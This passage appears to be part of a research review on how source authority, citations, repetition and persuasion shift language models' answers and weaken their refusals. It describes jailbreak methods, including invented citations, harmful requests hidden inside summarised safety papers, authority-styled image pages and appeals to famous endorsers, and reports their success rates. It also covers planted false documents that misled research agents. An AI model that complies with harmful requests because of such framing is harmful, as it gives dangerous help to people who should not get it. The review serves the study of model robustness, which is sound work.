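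Research papers and code repositories were not among the sources, so this study can't confirm the top of DarkCite's ranking.

### What can override the source

A weaker source can win simply by appearing twice. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media in three ways:

| How the social media information appeared | Average shift in preference | Which source the models preferred |
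|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points | Social media |
| One table listing both users | 6 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points | Social media |

Nearly all of the effect came from repeating tables, not from adding users. Two users had more influence when they had a table each than when they shared one, and a single user gained influence by repeating a table, so the models were not simply counting independent sources. Repeated information with no source also had more influence than information from a named source. People show a similar tendency, called the illusory truth effect.

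Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained Gemma 3 4B to answer as it would have without the repeated table, and added a prompt about credibility. In tests of government sources against unattributed information, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the preference for government sources from 29.6 points to 21.5.

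Newer work suggests that repetition affects some models more than others. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) measured how often models accepted a claim after reading one news report of it, three copies from the same outlet, or three copies from different outlets. The copies were identical and came from the same original story. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims after one report or three copies from the same outlet, but it accepted 71% when the copies came from three outlets. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the rates were 21%, 62% and 90%.

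When identical copies carried the well-known names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi-4 accepted only 55% of the claims, compared with 90% for three other outlets. The lower rate may be because identical text from three rival news organisations looks suspicious. A ranking of source types may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of particular outlets.

Statistics can also make a weak source more influential. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models read claims from four sources. Adding a valid method with statistics to the least influential source's claim made that source the most influential, and adding impossible statistics worked nearly as well. The models could usually spot a flawed method when they reviewed the claim alone, although some numerical errors were harder to catch. They mostly failed to use this ability when they read the claim alongside the other three. The effect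 of statistics makes the results from Bian and colleagues harder to interpret, because a fake research paper is more likely than a tweet to contain numbers.

These effects extend beyond small models answering multiple-choice questions. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report. They planted false documents in the search results, styling them as papers, news, blogs or posts and attributing them to institutions with high, medium or low authority. One false document raised the share of reports endorsing its conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%. Both the document's style and the institution's authority affected the result.

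Adding more false documents did not consistently raise the rate further. This seems to conflict with the repetition effect, but the extra documents were not word-for-word copies, and the first one had already persuaded the agents more than half the time.

### Where news ranks

The three main rankings overlap less than they seem to at first.

| Study | What the model had to do | Order, strongest first |
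|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Answer a harmful request | Papers and code repositories, then news, blogs and social media |
| Bian and colleagues | Answer a question after reading a false text | Papers, news, blogs, tweets |
| Schuster and colleagues | Choose between two conflicting facts | Government, newspapers, then people and social media users |

Social media is in the weakest group in each study, and research papers have the largest effect in both studies that included them. This only weakly supports a general preference for formal sources, because if the order were random, papers would come first one time in four among the four source types that Yang and Bian both tested. Only Yang and colleagues tested code repositories.

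News ranks second in both studies of facts but does worse in the jailbreak study, where Yang and colleagues group it with blogs and social media. The difference may be noise, or it may reflect what each kind of document usually contains. News reports describe events but rarely explain how to do something, such as pick a lock, while papers and repositories normally contain methods.

If that guess is right, sources that usually contain instructions would weaken refusals most, whether or not they are prestigious. A recipe site, for example, is much less prestigious than a national newspaper but a far more natural place to look up how long to boil an egg. Citing each one to a model trained to refuse cooking questions would help separate the effect of a source's authority from the effect of its fit with the request.

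### Why facts may not predict refusals

In the studies of facts, the source contains a claim that the model can accept, such as the fake paper's statement that water is toxic or the date of birth in the government table. A bare citation contains only a title, so the model has to supply the harmful information itself. A source's credibility may not matter if the source makes no claim.

The starting probabilities also differ. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the two answers were about equally plausible and neither was forbidden, so a small influence could change the outcome. A model that refuses a harmful request may be very unlikely to answer it. If naming a better source multiplied the odds of an answer by 2.33, a 50% chance would rise to 70%, but a 1% chance would rise only to 2.3%. The same source could therefore have a large measured effect in one experiment and almost none in the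 other.

A model's judgement of a source doesn't always predict its behaviour, even when both concern facts. Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the choices the models had made between tables. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the answers and the choices showed significant preferences in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues found that all five models they used as checkers had classified every planted document as false, yet agents built on three of those models still adopted the false conclusions.

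A highly credible source could make a refusal more likely. A model might treat a government report on a dangerous subject as reliable, but also as a sign that the subject is dangerous. Nobody seems to have tested this. The most direct test would use the same models and source labels in two experiments, one with conflicting claims about harmless subjects and one with requests that the models normally refuse, and compare how the labels rank in each.

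## Harmful requests placed inside a whole document

*Paper Summary Attack* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the target model a whole document rather than a bare citation, which contains little more than a title. The attack has an AI model shorten a real research paper section by section, then places the harmful request inside the shortened text as though it belonged there. The target model then reads a long academic document that is almost entirely harmless.

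The paper can be unrelated to the request. For example, a question about how long to boil an egg could sit inside a summary of a paper about glaciers. An attacker can therefore reuse one summary with any question, whereas DarkCite requires a new invented reference for each request.

Bian and colleagues found that false statements mislead models more when they are styled as research papers than as tweets. Lin and colleagues reasoned from this that papers might also weaken refusals. They tested the idea on models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their success rates apply to the models of early 2025.

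### Papers from six fields

In a preliminary test, Lin and colleagues compared six academic fields. They placed harmful questions inside summaries of ten papers from each field and sent the summaries to four models.

| Field of the paper | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.2% | 42.8% | 45.6% | 0% |
| Chemistry | 25.6% | 32.4% | 38.9% | 0% |
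| Psychology | 18.9% | 47.2% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Biology | 16.8% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Geography | 14.1% | 62.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Language-model safety | 28.0% | 72.9% | 52.5% | 25.8% |

Safety papers, which discuss how to attack or protect language models, had the largest effect on all four models. They were the only papers that worked on Claude. Their lead was smaller on the other models. It was about seven points over physics on GPT-4o and 2.4 points over chemistry on Llama 3.1. With ten papers per field, one or two unusually effective papers could produce a lead that small.

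The gaps between the other fields are harder to dismiss. GPT-4o's rate was 45.6% with physics papers and 4.8% with geography papers. Both kinds are academic, and the same model shortened them in the same way, so academic form alone can't explain the effect.

The paper's field may need to be related to the request. Some harmful requests concern weapons or dangerous substances, which are closer to physics and chemistry than to geography. This explanation would fit GPT-4o's results but not Vicuna's, where geography papers reached 62.3% and biology papers only 4.5%. The individual papers may have mattered more than their fields.

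It is also unclear exactly what these percentages measure. A judge scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5, and in the main test only a 5 counted as a success. Suppose that 25.8% of Claude's answers to prompts with safety papers scored 5 and all the others scored 1. The average score would then be

0.258 × 5 + 0.742 × 1 = 2.03,

but Lin and colleagues report an average of 1.89, which is lower than the minimum possible. Four of the six averages for Llama 3.1 are too low in the same way. One explanation would be that a question counted as a success if any of several papers worked, while the average covered every answer. In that case, the percentages overstate what a single document can do.

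The test also lacked an ordinary document for comparison, such as a long recipe or a bus timetable, so it cannot separate the effect of academic papers from the effect of burying a question in a lot of other text.

### Papers about attacks and papers about defences

The only safety papers that got past Claude's refusals were about alignment and defence, meaning ways to make models safer or block jailbreaks. Papers about attacks failed, so Lin and colleagues tested the two kinds separately in their main experiment.

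The 100 test questions came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, a similar set, with ten questions in each of ten risk categories. Each question was tried with six attack papers and six defence papers, each covering a different type of method. A question counted as a success for a group of papers if at least one of the six tries worked. Randomness in the models' answers was turned off, so the tries differed only in the paper used. GPT-4o judged the answers.

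| Target model | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 98% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98% |
| Average | 64% | 83% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered almost every question placed inside a defence paper and none placed inside an attack paper. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern. With 100 questions per condition, these gaps are too wide to be due to chance.

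If six papers were equally effective and independent, each would need a success rate of only 44% for their combined rate to reach 97%. But papers on three kinds of defence, including the detection of suspicious prompts, did much better than that on their own, with mostly 8.0 to 9.8 successes per ten questions on Claude.

The attack's advantage over other jailbreaks was clearest on Claude, where none of the five others Lin and colleagues tried scored above 11%. On average, attack papers did slightly worse than a method that disguises requests as programming tasks, which scored 69% in up to seven tries. Lin and colleagues report no results for plain requests, but four of the other jailbreaks scored 0% on Claude, which suggests that plain requests would rarely have worked on it.

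The asymmetry doesn't seem to follow from a developer's general approach to safety, because Meta's Llama-2 was more vulnerable to attack papers while its Llama 3.1 was far more vulnerable to defence papers. Llama Guard also missed most of the prompts built on defence papers. Safety training may have made some models more likely to refuse when a text is about jailbreaks, and less likely to refuse when it is about preventing them. That would fit the results for Claude and Llama 3.1, but it doesn't explain those for GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the cause needs further study.

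### Swapping the labels

Attack papers and defence papers differ in content as well as stated topic. To separate the effects of these differences, Lin and colleagues kept the summaries but told the model that attack papers were defence papers, and vice versa.

Lin and colleagues report that, on Llama 3.1, this swap markedly raised the success rate of attack papers labelled as defence papers and substantially lowered that of defence papers labelled as attack papers. The swap would have changed nothing if only the content mattered, and would have exchanged the original rates of 31% for attack papers and 100% for defence papers if only the label mattered. They describe the pattern for GPT-4o and Claude as similar. For GPT-4o, this presumably means that the "attack" label raised the success rate, since attack papers had worked better on it before the swap.

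The stated topic therefore explains at least part of the asymmetry. This weakens Lin and colleagues' suggestion that safety papers work because they give the model jailbreak techniques to apply, since changing the label doesn't change which techniques the text contains.

The label swap is weaker evidence about the effect of authority, because both labels describe a research paper. A test of authority would present the same summary once as a journal article and once as, say, a student's notes. The label is also only the user's claim about the text, so a model that follows it may be agreeing with the user as much as deferring to the source.

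He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, studied an attack that combines a long conversation about AI research, including a jailbreak paper, with several other techniques. They replaced the jailbreak paper with other papers, or left it out, and ran each version on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Paper in the conversation | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
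| A jailbreak paper | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| A paper on learning from human feedback | 82% | 78% | 78% |
| A paper on Constitutional AI, a safety-training method | 84% | 82% | 66% |
| A paper on Spanner, a database system | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| No paper | 82% | 80% | 64% |

Leaving out the paper lowered the success rate by no more than eight points, or four requests out of 50. Replacing it with the database paper lowered the rate by 18 to 22 points. The conversation seems to have worked best when everything in it concerned AI safety. This fits the label swap, where the stated topic mattered even though every document was a paper. If an academic source lent the request authority, the database paper should have raised the success rate, or at least not lowered it.

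He and Li also found that a research discussion alone does little to weaken refusals. When they followed one with a direct harmful request, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max answered none of the 50 requests. Lin and colleagues had reached a 92% success rate on GPT-4o with attack papers. The two studies used different questions and numbers of tries, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between them, but the gap is so large that the position of the request probably matters. Models may be less likely to refuse a question that seems to be part of a document than the same question asked after it.

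### Pages that only look authoritative

If signs of authority weaken refusals by themselves, they should work without the text of any paper. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dressed in Authority* on models that accept images. They took harmful requests that came with a photograph, reworded them neutrally, and placed each request and its photograph on a page in an official or scholarly style. The text sent with the image looked harmless.

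The pages came in eight designs, which imitated *The New York Times*, police records, incident reports, a government website, and scientific journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. For each request, the system picked the design that best suited the subject.

Across 2,500 requests, the attack succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-4.1, 66% on GPT-4o, 68% on Qwen-VL-Max and 65% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu and colleagues then tried 500 of the requests on three newer models.

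| Target model | Original request | Styled page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 7.8% | 63.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 18.6% | 60.2% |

The judge, GPT-4o, doesn't seem to have inflated these rates. In a sample of 100 answers, it counted 65 successes and human experts counted 69.

Rewording alone accounted for a little under half of the increase in GPT-4o's rate. Averaged over the five categories of request, the rate rose from 9% to 35% when Liu and colleagues only reworded the request, and to 66% with the full attack.

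The look of the page explains only part of the rest, because the last step, like DarkCite, also changed the task. When the accompanying instruction was only to describe the image, the average success rate was 10.2%. With three instructions that went beyond description, it was between 56.0% and 57.8%. An authoritative page had little effect unless the task also invited the model to supply the missing information.

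Liu and colleagues ran two more tests to isolate the visual cues. In the first, they removed the logos from pages in two of the styles and tested the pages on GPT-4o. The success rate fell from 74.0% to 53.7% for *Nature* pages and from 41.6% to 26.6% for *New York Times* pages. Because the attack still worked fairly often, they conclude that models respond more to the whole design, including columns and headings, than to any one logo.

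In the second test, they removed every visual sign of authority and left the text and photograph on a blank background. The success rate dropped substantially. This is the better evidence that appearance matters, because the text and photograph stayed the same.

Accidental details of an image can have effects as large as those of the logos. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an image attack that differed in padding and borders, and found success rates 19 percentage points apart on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Removing the logos lowered the success rate by 20 points for *Nature* and 15 for *The New York Times*, but Liu and colleagues had to regenerate the pages to remove them, which may have changed other details. Chen and colleagues' figure comes from a single run on a different model, so it is a reason for caution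 about the logo result but doesn't refute it.

The higher success rate for *Nature* pages could come entirely from the requests placed on them, so it doesn't show that models defer more to journals than to newspapers. Liu and colleagues matched designs to subjects, and they consider journal pages suited to requests about drugs and newspaper pages to requests involving discrimination or violence. On GPT-4o, the full attack succeeded least often with discrimination requests, at 32%, compared with 82% for drugs and other dangerous substances. To rank the designs, an experiment would have to put the same requests on both.

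### What has changed since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Paper Summary Attack on newer models. Reruns of other attacks suggest its success rates would now be lower, at least on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them all on AdvBench with the same judge. The average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. In *Paper2Skill* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues had an AI system write test cases from the descriptions of 30 jailbreaks. These succeeded 11% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 31% on GPT-5.5, but 91% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the decline in success rates doesn't extend to every developer.

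Newer Claude models also did well in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), where no family of attacks succeeded in more than 9% of attempts. That figure isn't directly comparable with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 97%, because the 97% figure allowed six tries. An attack that worked in 8.5% of attempts could succeed at least once in six independent tries up to about 41% of the time.

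After telling developers about their attack, He and Li repeated it on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and saw a similar decline. The attack's success rate on the 50 AdvBench requests was 38%, compared with 86% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Some of the difference between old and new results may come from the measurements. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published success rates sometimes can't be reproduced, partly because the models and test settings differ.

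A model with a low average attack success rate can also be vulnerable to requests placed inside documents. GPT-OSS-120B completely resisted half of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues tried, but an attack that placed the request inside a crime report and asked for an analysis succeeded 51.1% of the time.

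## Whether the cited work has to be real or prestigious

DarkCite invents its references, while the Paper Summary Attack starts from real papers. A developer could look up each source and turn away requests that cite works that don't exist, but if real citations weaken refusals too, an attacker can get past that check by citing a real paper on the same subject.

Nobody seems to have compared real and invented citations on the same harmful requests. The closest evidence comes from *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* by Khurana, Ramana and Kumar, but its benchmark of 220,564 prompts, AuthorityBench, measures factual errors, not compliance with harmful requests. The models refused fewer than 2% of the prompts, and the researchers excluded those refusals from their results.

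### Four versions of a claim

AuthorityBench contains 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each one appears with a real citation, with an invented citation, and with no citation for comparison. With a claim about water at sea level, the four cited versions would be:

| | Real citation | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | "Water boils at 100 °C", citing a paper that exists | "Water boils at 100 °C", citing a paper that doesn't exist |
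| False claim | "Water boils at 80 °C", citing a paper that exists | "Water boils at 80 °C", citing a paper that doesn't exist |

A model that judged claims purely on their merits would ignore the citation. If it deferred to sources instead, adding a citation would lead it to accept more claims, whether true or false, so it would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones.

A "real" citation in AuthorityBench is one that exists, whether or not it supports the claim. Half the citations come from a different field by design. Even within science, the claims come from exam questions and the papers from a separate collection, so many of the papers are probably unrelated to the claim. Khurana and colleagues had no suitable citations for general knowledge and borrowed them from the other three fields, so a real medical paper could appear as the source for the year a pop group formed.

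The citations also give only an author, a publication and a year. A model has little chance of telling whether such a reference is real, since many surnames, journals and years could plausibly go together. DarkCite's references add a title, which gives a model more to check.

### More errors on true claims

Khurana and colleagues tested three small models on the full set and four other models on a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. The table shows how often each model gave a false answer when a true claim came with an invented citation, and how such a citation affected its errors on false claims.

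| Model | Errors on true claims with an invented citation | Increase over no citation | Errors on false claims with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 22 points | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37% | 20 points | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 15 points | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | 10 points | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 41% | 4 points | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24% | 4 points | More |
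| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16% | 3 points | No clear change |

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. The increase was 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini and 2.8 for DeepSeek, compared with 19.6 and 3.2 for invented citations, so most of the effect on these two models doesn't depend on the work being invented.

Khurana and colleagues say that every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, but in their own results two models did worse on false claims with no citation. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42% of false claims with no citation, compared with 24% of true claims with invented citations. For DeepSeek, the figures were 19% and 16%.

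Legal claims were the least affected. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive style of legal citations makes models more careful. DeepSeek made errors on 7% of legal claims with legal citations, but on 36% of those with citations from other fields. The real legal citations came from the same court texts as the claims, so some may have been the correct source for the claim.

### Deference or doubt

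Invented citations made three models more accurate on false claims, cutting the error rate by 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.9 points for Llama, and an amount in between for GPT 5.4 mini. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the citation may have prompted these models to examine the claim more closely.

But closer examination should also reduce errors on true claims, and these three models had the largest increases in such errors. A simpler explanation is that the citation made them more likely to reject any claim, true or false, which is the opposite of source deference. If every error was either accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 68% of true claims and 17% of false ones without a citation, and 53% and 10% with an invented one.

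Citations increase false answers overall for all seven models, but this result is an average that combines these opposite effects. Claude's 15-point increase on true claims and 6.5-point decrease on false ones average to an increase of about four points.

The judge could also have caused some of the increase on true claims. The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model that gave each answer a single label, hallucinated or not. Its prompt included the correct label for the claim and details of the source. If a model replied that water does boil at 100 °C and that the cited study confirms it, the judge might have labeled the answer hallucinated because the study doesn't exist. This would count as an error on a true claim even though the model got the fact right.

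With invented citations, Llama and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave answers that the judge labelled false for more than 77% of true general-knowledge claims. It would be surprising if Claude denied three-quarters of simple facts because of a reference, so it seems likely that the judge sometimes mistook a rejection of the source for a rejection of the claim. Labelling each answer's verdict on the claim separately from its verdict on the source would show whether this happened.

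People checked a sample of 1,500 answers, and their agreement with the judge seems to have been good, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83. That still implies disagreement on about 7% or 8% of answers, more than the whole increase for three of the models. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out, but mistakes that are more common when a citation is present would not.

### An earlier test with false claims

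*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) presents FalseCite, a dataset of about 82,000 claims, all of them false. One states that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998, and the version with a citation credits this to experts at a pop culture website. Some citations match the topic of the claim, while others are random.

| Model | No citation | Matching citation | Random citation |
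|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 46% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 61% | 64% |

Here all three models made more errors on false claims when given a citation, as source deference would predict. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose by about 40 points, while the newer GPT 5.4 mini became more accurate on false claims in AuthorityBench. This difference doesn't establish that newer models defer less to citations, because Llama 3.1 8B, released the same month as GPT-4o-mini, also became more accurate in AuthorityBench, and the two studies used different prompts and judges.

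FalseCite's judge, GPT-4.1, was also fairly unreliable, correctly identifying false answers 75.2% of the time on a separate test. Mao and colleagues told it to judge the claim, not the citation, but it still marked answers as false when the citation was completely implausible. That could explain why random citations seemed to do more harm than matching ones.

### Whether models can tell the difference

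Real and invented citations could have similar effects because models often can't tell them apart. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna 3,356 full references and asked it to identify the bad ones without looking anything up. It caught only 120 of the 467 bad references (26%) and wrongly flagged 54 of the 2,889 good ones.

GPT-5.2 had caught 366 of the same bad references in an earlier study, but it had also flagged 1,379 good ones, or nearly half, which makes it of little use for screening. More than half of the bad references that Tong and colleagues examined closely were real works with mistakes in the details, usually the authors' names, so these rates may not apply to works that are entirely made up.

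Real and invented evidence also had about the same effect in an experiment with financial data. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked models to predict short-term price movements, which are close to coin flips. The models could make a prediction, search for more information, or decline because nobody could know the answer. They made a prediction 24.5% of the time when they saw no market data, 37.6% when they saw a panel of genuine data, and 36.8% when every figure on the panel was invented.

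This is slightly closer to a jailbreak than AuthorityBench is, because the models had the option to decline. They had a different reason to decline than they would in a jailbreak, though, and a price chart is not a citation. The effect also varied a lot between models. In a related test of twelve models, three responded strongly to the data panels and four never made a prediction, whatever they saw.

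### Famous journals and authors' names

AuthorityBench's invented citations used 480 publications in four tiers of prestige. Each model's error rates differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points between the best and worst tiers, and never rose or fell steadily with prestige. Each model tested on the smaller sample received fewer than 2,000 invented citations per tier, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two points. The region suggested by an author's surname also made little difference, with gaps of 0.7 to 1.9 points in the models tested on the full set.

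Khurana and colleagues conclude that prestige is irrelevant, but their measure could miss a real effect because the error rates for each tier seem to combine true and false claims. Suppose that citing a famous journal makes a model accept five more claims in every hundred, whether or not they are true. It will then make five fewer errors per hundred true claims and five more per hundred false ones. Because half the claims are true, its overall error rate won't change. The measure could miss an effect of authors' names for the same reason.

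Studies without this problem suggest that prestige can matter. Zhu and colleagues planted documents that all supported false conclusions, and found that the authority of the institution named in a document affected how often research agents adopted the document's conclusion.

Prestige also affects which papers models recommend. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose the best of ten papers for a research question. They kept the titles and abstracts fixed but swapped the authors, publications and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers. The recommendation changed 39.2% of the time, although some changes may have been random because the models ran at their default settings.

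Top-tier papers received 52.1% of recommendations with their own details and 32.5% after the swap. Yet when Jinadu and colleagues gave mid-tier papers elite details and left the other papers unchanged, the models chose those mid-tier papers only slightly more often than chance. In a pilot with three small models, where a paper was published had the most influence, and the authors' institutions had almost none.

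An author's institution does seem to matter in some tasks. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that an AI reviewer gave identical manuscripts lower quality scores when their authors came from less prestigious institutions.

The choice of models can't fully explain the difference. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) had four models score otherwise identical candidates for jobs, loans and grants on a scale from 0 to 10. A publication in *Nature* instead of a little-known journal raised the average score by 1.9 points, while the candidate's name made no clear difference. The journal raised scores by 2.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had shown no consistent preference for prestigious journals in AuthorityBench.

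A model has a reason to consider prestige when it assesses a candidate, because publishing in a selective journal is evidence about the candidate. The boiling point of water, however, is the same wherever someone publishes it. Summarising a harmful paper seems closer to the second case, since the journal's name doesn't make the summary easier to write or less dangerous.

The wording around a citation may matter more than the journal. In AuthorityBench, the citation's format changed error rates by 4 to 17 points, depending on the model. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two worst formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year was the least harmful for six. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that five open models followed a wrong answer least often when the source wording was hedged and most often when it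 referred to a "verified source". DarkCite's fixed prompt also includes an assurance that its invented reference is credible, which may help the attack more than the journal's name does.

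## Named experts and institutions compared with cited documents

A citation might weaken refusals by turning a request for instructions into a request to summarize a document. Or it might work as an appeal to authority, in which case "a famous chemist says so" should be about as effective as a journal reference. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, treats citing trusted sources, real or made up, as a form of persuasion, alongside flattery and coercion.

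Experiments on persuasion can test part of this idea, because some of them changed little except the identity of the person the prompt mentioned.

### Forty persuasion techniques

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced persuasion prompts, one of the attacks that Yang and colleagues compared with DarkCite. The paper lists 40 persuasion techniques from fields such as psychology, sociology and marketing. Expert endorsement, authority endorsement and evidence-based persuasion are the closest to a citation. Others, such as compliments and time pressure, need no source.

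Zeng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any technique they named. They took three requests from each of 14 risk categories, which GPT-3.5 had blocked when asked plainly. The trained model wrote 20 versions of each request with each technique, and the researchers sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5. A prompt succeeded only if the judge, GPT-4, gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness scores.

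Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats did poorly. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025), which built on this work, also lists evidence-based persuasion and misrepresentation among the most effective techniques, but not expert endorsement.

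This ranking doesn't suggest that authority is special. A logical appeal needs no source, and misrepresentation can mean that users lie about themselves, for instance by claiming to be forensic scientists. A model that believes the lie is showing user agreement rather than source deference. The best technique also depended on the request. Logical appeal worked well for unauthorised legal advice and less well for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotion did the opposite. With only three requests per category, some of these differences may be due to chance.

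The experiment also can't isolate the techniques' effects, because the rewriting changed much more than the appeal. In one published example, the rewritten prompt is a request for only a high-level description. Authority endorsement may therefore have worked partly because it came with milder requests, and DarkCite has the same problem.

### A famous endorser and an unknown one

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, ran a better-controlled experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The team included Robert Cialdini, the psychologist known for the seven principles of persuasion they tested. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. For each principle and request, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context, and ran each 1,000 times.

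In the authority test, the user claimed to have just spoken to someone who had promised the model would help. The persuasive prompt named a world-famous AI developer, and the control named an unknown person with no knowledge of AI.

| Prompt | Insulted the user | Explained how to make lidocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 18.8% | 0.7% |
| Endorsed by the unknown person | 31.9% | 4.7% |
| Endorsed by the famous developer | 72.4% | 95.2% |

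The figures for the request alone are the control from a test of another principle. GPT-4o mini complied more often when someone who knows nothing about AI endorsed the request than when no one did. The gap between this endorser and the famous developer is therefore probably explained little by the first making the model less cooperative.

These prompts cited no document and left the task unchanged, so an appeal to authority can weaken refusals even without a source for the content, at least in this model.

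The developer was a famous AI expert with no special knowledge of how to make lidocaine, but might plausibly know what a chatbot is allowed to do. The endorsement may therefore have worked as a kind of permission, and citing a journal article wouldn't do this.

The 90-point increase for lidocaine is also an extreme result. Across all seven principles, persuasion raised compliance by about 39 points, from 33.3% to 72.0%. When Meincke and colleagues tried three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase was 28 points. Commitment (getting the model to agree to something smaller first) was the most reliable principle in these further tests, and the ranking of the others changed.

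### What a matched control can reveal

The flattery test shows how misleading a comparison with the bare request can be. A prompt that praised the model got an explanation of how to make lidocaine 99.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the request alone. The control prompt, which praised humans instead, succeeded 99.9% of the time. Flattering the model therefore had no measurable effect on this request, and the wording that the two prompts shared must have caused the increase.

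DarkCite has only the comparison with the bare request, so the wording around its citation could be having a similar effect.

The matched prompts about the famous developer and the unknown person differed in the name, the level of fame and the stated knowledge of AI, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. It does rule out explanations based on the rest of the prompt, such as its friendly tone or the mention of a conversation.

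### 126,000 conversations with newer models

In May 2026, *PNAS* published a larger study from most of the same team, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. They asked how to make six regulated substances, including a steroid, an opioid and a stimulant, and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type.

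Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so the 35.3% does not estimate how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. According to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), the figures also include partial answers, which left out details such as temperatures or exact amounts.

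| Principle | What the persuasive prompt used | Control | Persuasive prompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request first | 47% | 83% | 36 points |
| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% | 22 points |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 points |
| Authority | A famous scientist | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 54% | 63% | 9 points |
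| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 points |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% | 7 points |

Authority had a moderate effect, but different wording could easily change the ranking, and Meincke and colleagues caution against treating it as general.

The figures for authority are averages across the three models. Authority raised compliance in each model, as all 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, 19 of them statistically significant. But the size of the increase may have varied a lot between models. For requests about one steroid, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking was the model's "sister" instead of a stranger, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication. That is far more than the average effect of unity. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) also reports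 that models differ in which principles sway them.

The control for authority was tighter than in 2025. Both prompts described the same scene, with a famous scientist and a stranger standing nearby, and differed only in which of them asked the question. The famous name appeared in both prompts, so its presence alone can't explain the ten-point increase.

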